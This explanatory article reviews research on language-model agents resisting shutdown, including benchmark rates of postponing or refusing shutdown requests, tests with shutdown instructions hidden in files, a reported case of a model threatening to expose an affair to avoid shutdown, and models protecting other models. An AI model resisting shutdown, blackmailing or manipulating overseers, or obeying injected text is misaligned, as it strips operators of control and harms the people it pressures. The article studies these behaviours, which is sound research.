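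Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single, harmless task in which one model accounted for most of the persistent resistance. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* has since reported similar behaviour in a second setting. A language model steering a robot dog around a room sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown after seeing a person press the button. Explicit instructions made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

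*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of tasks. The researchers inserted a shutdown request into recordings of coding agents at work and asked each model to respond. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 real sessions from SWE-chat. With six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, this made 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their authorised operator. A model failed to comply if it postponed the shutdown, refused it or kept working.

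The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues had also run the benchmark tests without a signature check. In a further test, they hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Hidden requests obeyed, out of 32 |
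|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Some of the agents' disobedience when they had no signature check was therefore reasonable caution. Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine requests when it could not verify them, but it also ignored 31 of the 32 hidden requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all genuine requests, but an outsider could have stopped it by putting a line of text in a file.

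### Confusion, unfinished work or training

A model might resist shutdown because it misunderstands its instructions, because it has a general tendency to finish tasks, or because interrupted episodes scored badly during training. Each cause needs a different remedy. Clearer instructions would help with the first, but only changing how engineers treat interrupted episodes would address the last.

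Confusion about the instructions explains much of the behaviour in Palisade's maths test. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* ran a version of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times under each set of instructions. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem and so let the shutdown happen. The model complied in 7% of runs under the initial instructions, and in 84% when the prompt warned it to allow a shutdown. Compliance reached 100% when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, and stayed there when the model was told that a newer one would replace it. The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini, and a one-week project published by BlueDot also found full compliance from o4-mini once the instructions were clear.

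The researchers then returned to the unclear instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the maths was finished. All three models complied every time. This is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, but it doesn't distinguish confusion from a tendency to finish tasks, because once the task is finished the models have no conflicting instructions to misread and no work to protect. Clearer instructions don't settle the matter either. A commenter on the post argued that the models recognised shutdown as an obstacle to their task but gave more weight to an explicit order. Another commenter replied that following the instruction to do the maths was enough to explain the results.

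The signature check in *ShutdownMod* separates the two explanations better because it removes doubt about who sent the request. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check confirmed the operator's identity. In one test on SWE-bench, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because its repair was complete but not yet submitted. Requests that cancelled the task, and so left nothing to finish, produced the least non-compliance in all three sets of recordings. These results suggest that some models tend to put unfinished work first.

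Some non-compliance still came from confusion. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that also ordered it to stop as a reason to work faster. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few used the check. The stated reasons are only a rough guide, because a model's explanation may not match the cause of its behaviour, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no explanation.

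If training rewards only completed work, a model may learn to pursue completion, and any shutdown before the end would interfere with that goal. *The Veto Variable* cites a theoretical argument by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) that an agent with a goal compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. A developer could therefore remove every interrupted episode from the training data and still end up with an agent that avoids shutdown.

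These tests could miss an incentive learned from interrupted episodes. In the announcements example, the agent changes its behavior before anybody presses stop, but *ShutdownMod* measures only what happens after a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 reported that the model tried to prevent its own shutdown. As Thorstad describes it, the model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. We cannot tell from this one scenario which part of the model's training caused the behavior. Human writing is another possible source. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which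 models acted to protect other models, and the researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing patterns from human data.

### Comparing training methods

Testing models before and after a given kind of training would give better evidence about its effects. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports one such comparison, by Perez and colleagues in 2023. In questionnaires, models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown the more they had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. That training usually scores complete answers, so the preference probably did not come from having tasks interrupted. Their answers to questions about shutdown also may not predict what an agent does in the middle of a task.

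Cullen and colleagues' experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Their four language models paid to postpone shutdown less often after training with the new reward than after ordinary fine-tuning. The reward can therefore affect choices about shutdown, but the training did not involve users interrupting a task. The differences between models in *ShutdownMod* don't show how the training algorithm affects responses to interruption, because the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways.

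A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks, with simulated users who stop the agent more often after it announces a change. The first copy would receive 0 for stopped episodes, the second would train without those episodes, and the third would never be stopped. If only the first copy learned not to announce changes, the cause would be how the stops were scored. The agents in *MIMESIS* already train with simulated users, so the experiment looks feasible.
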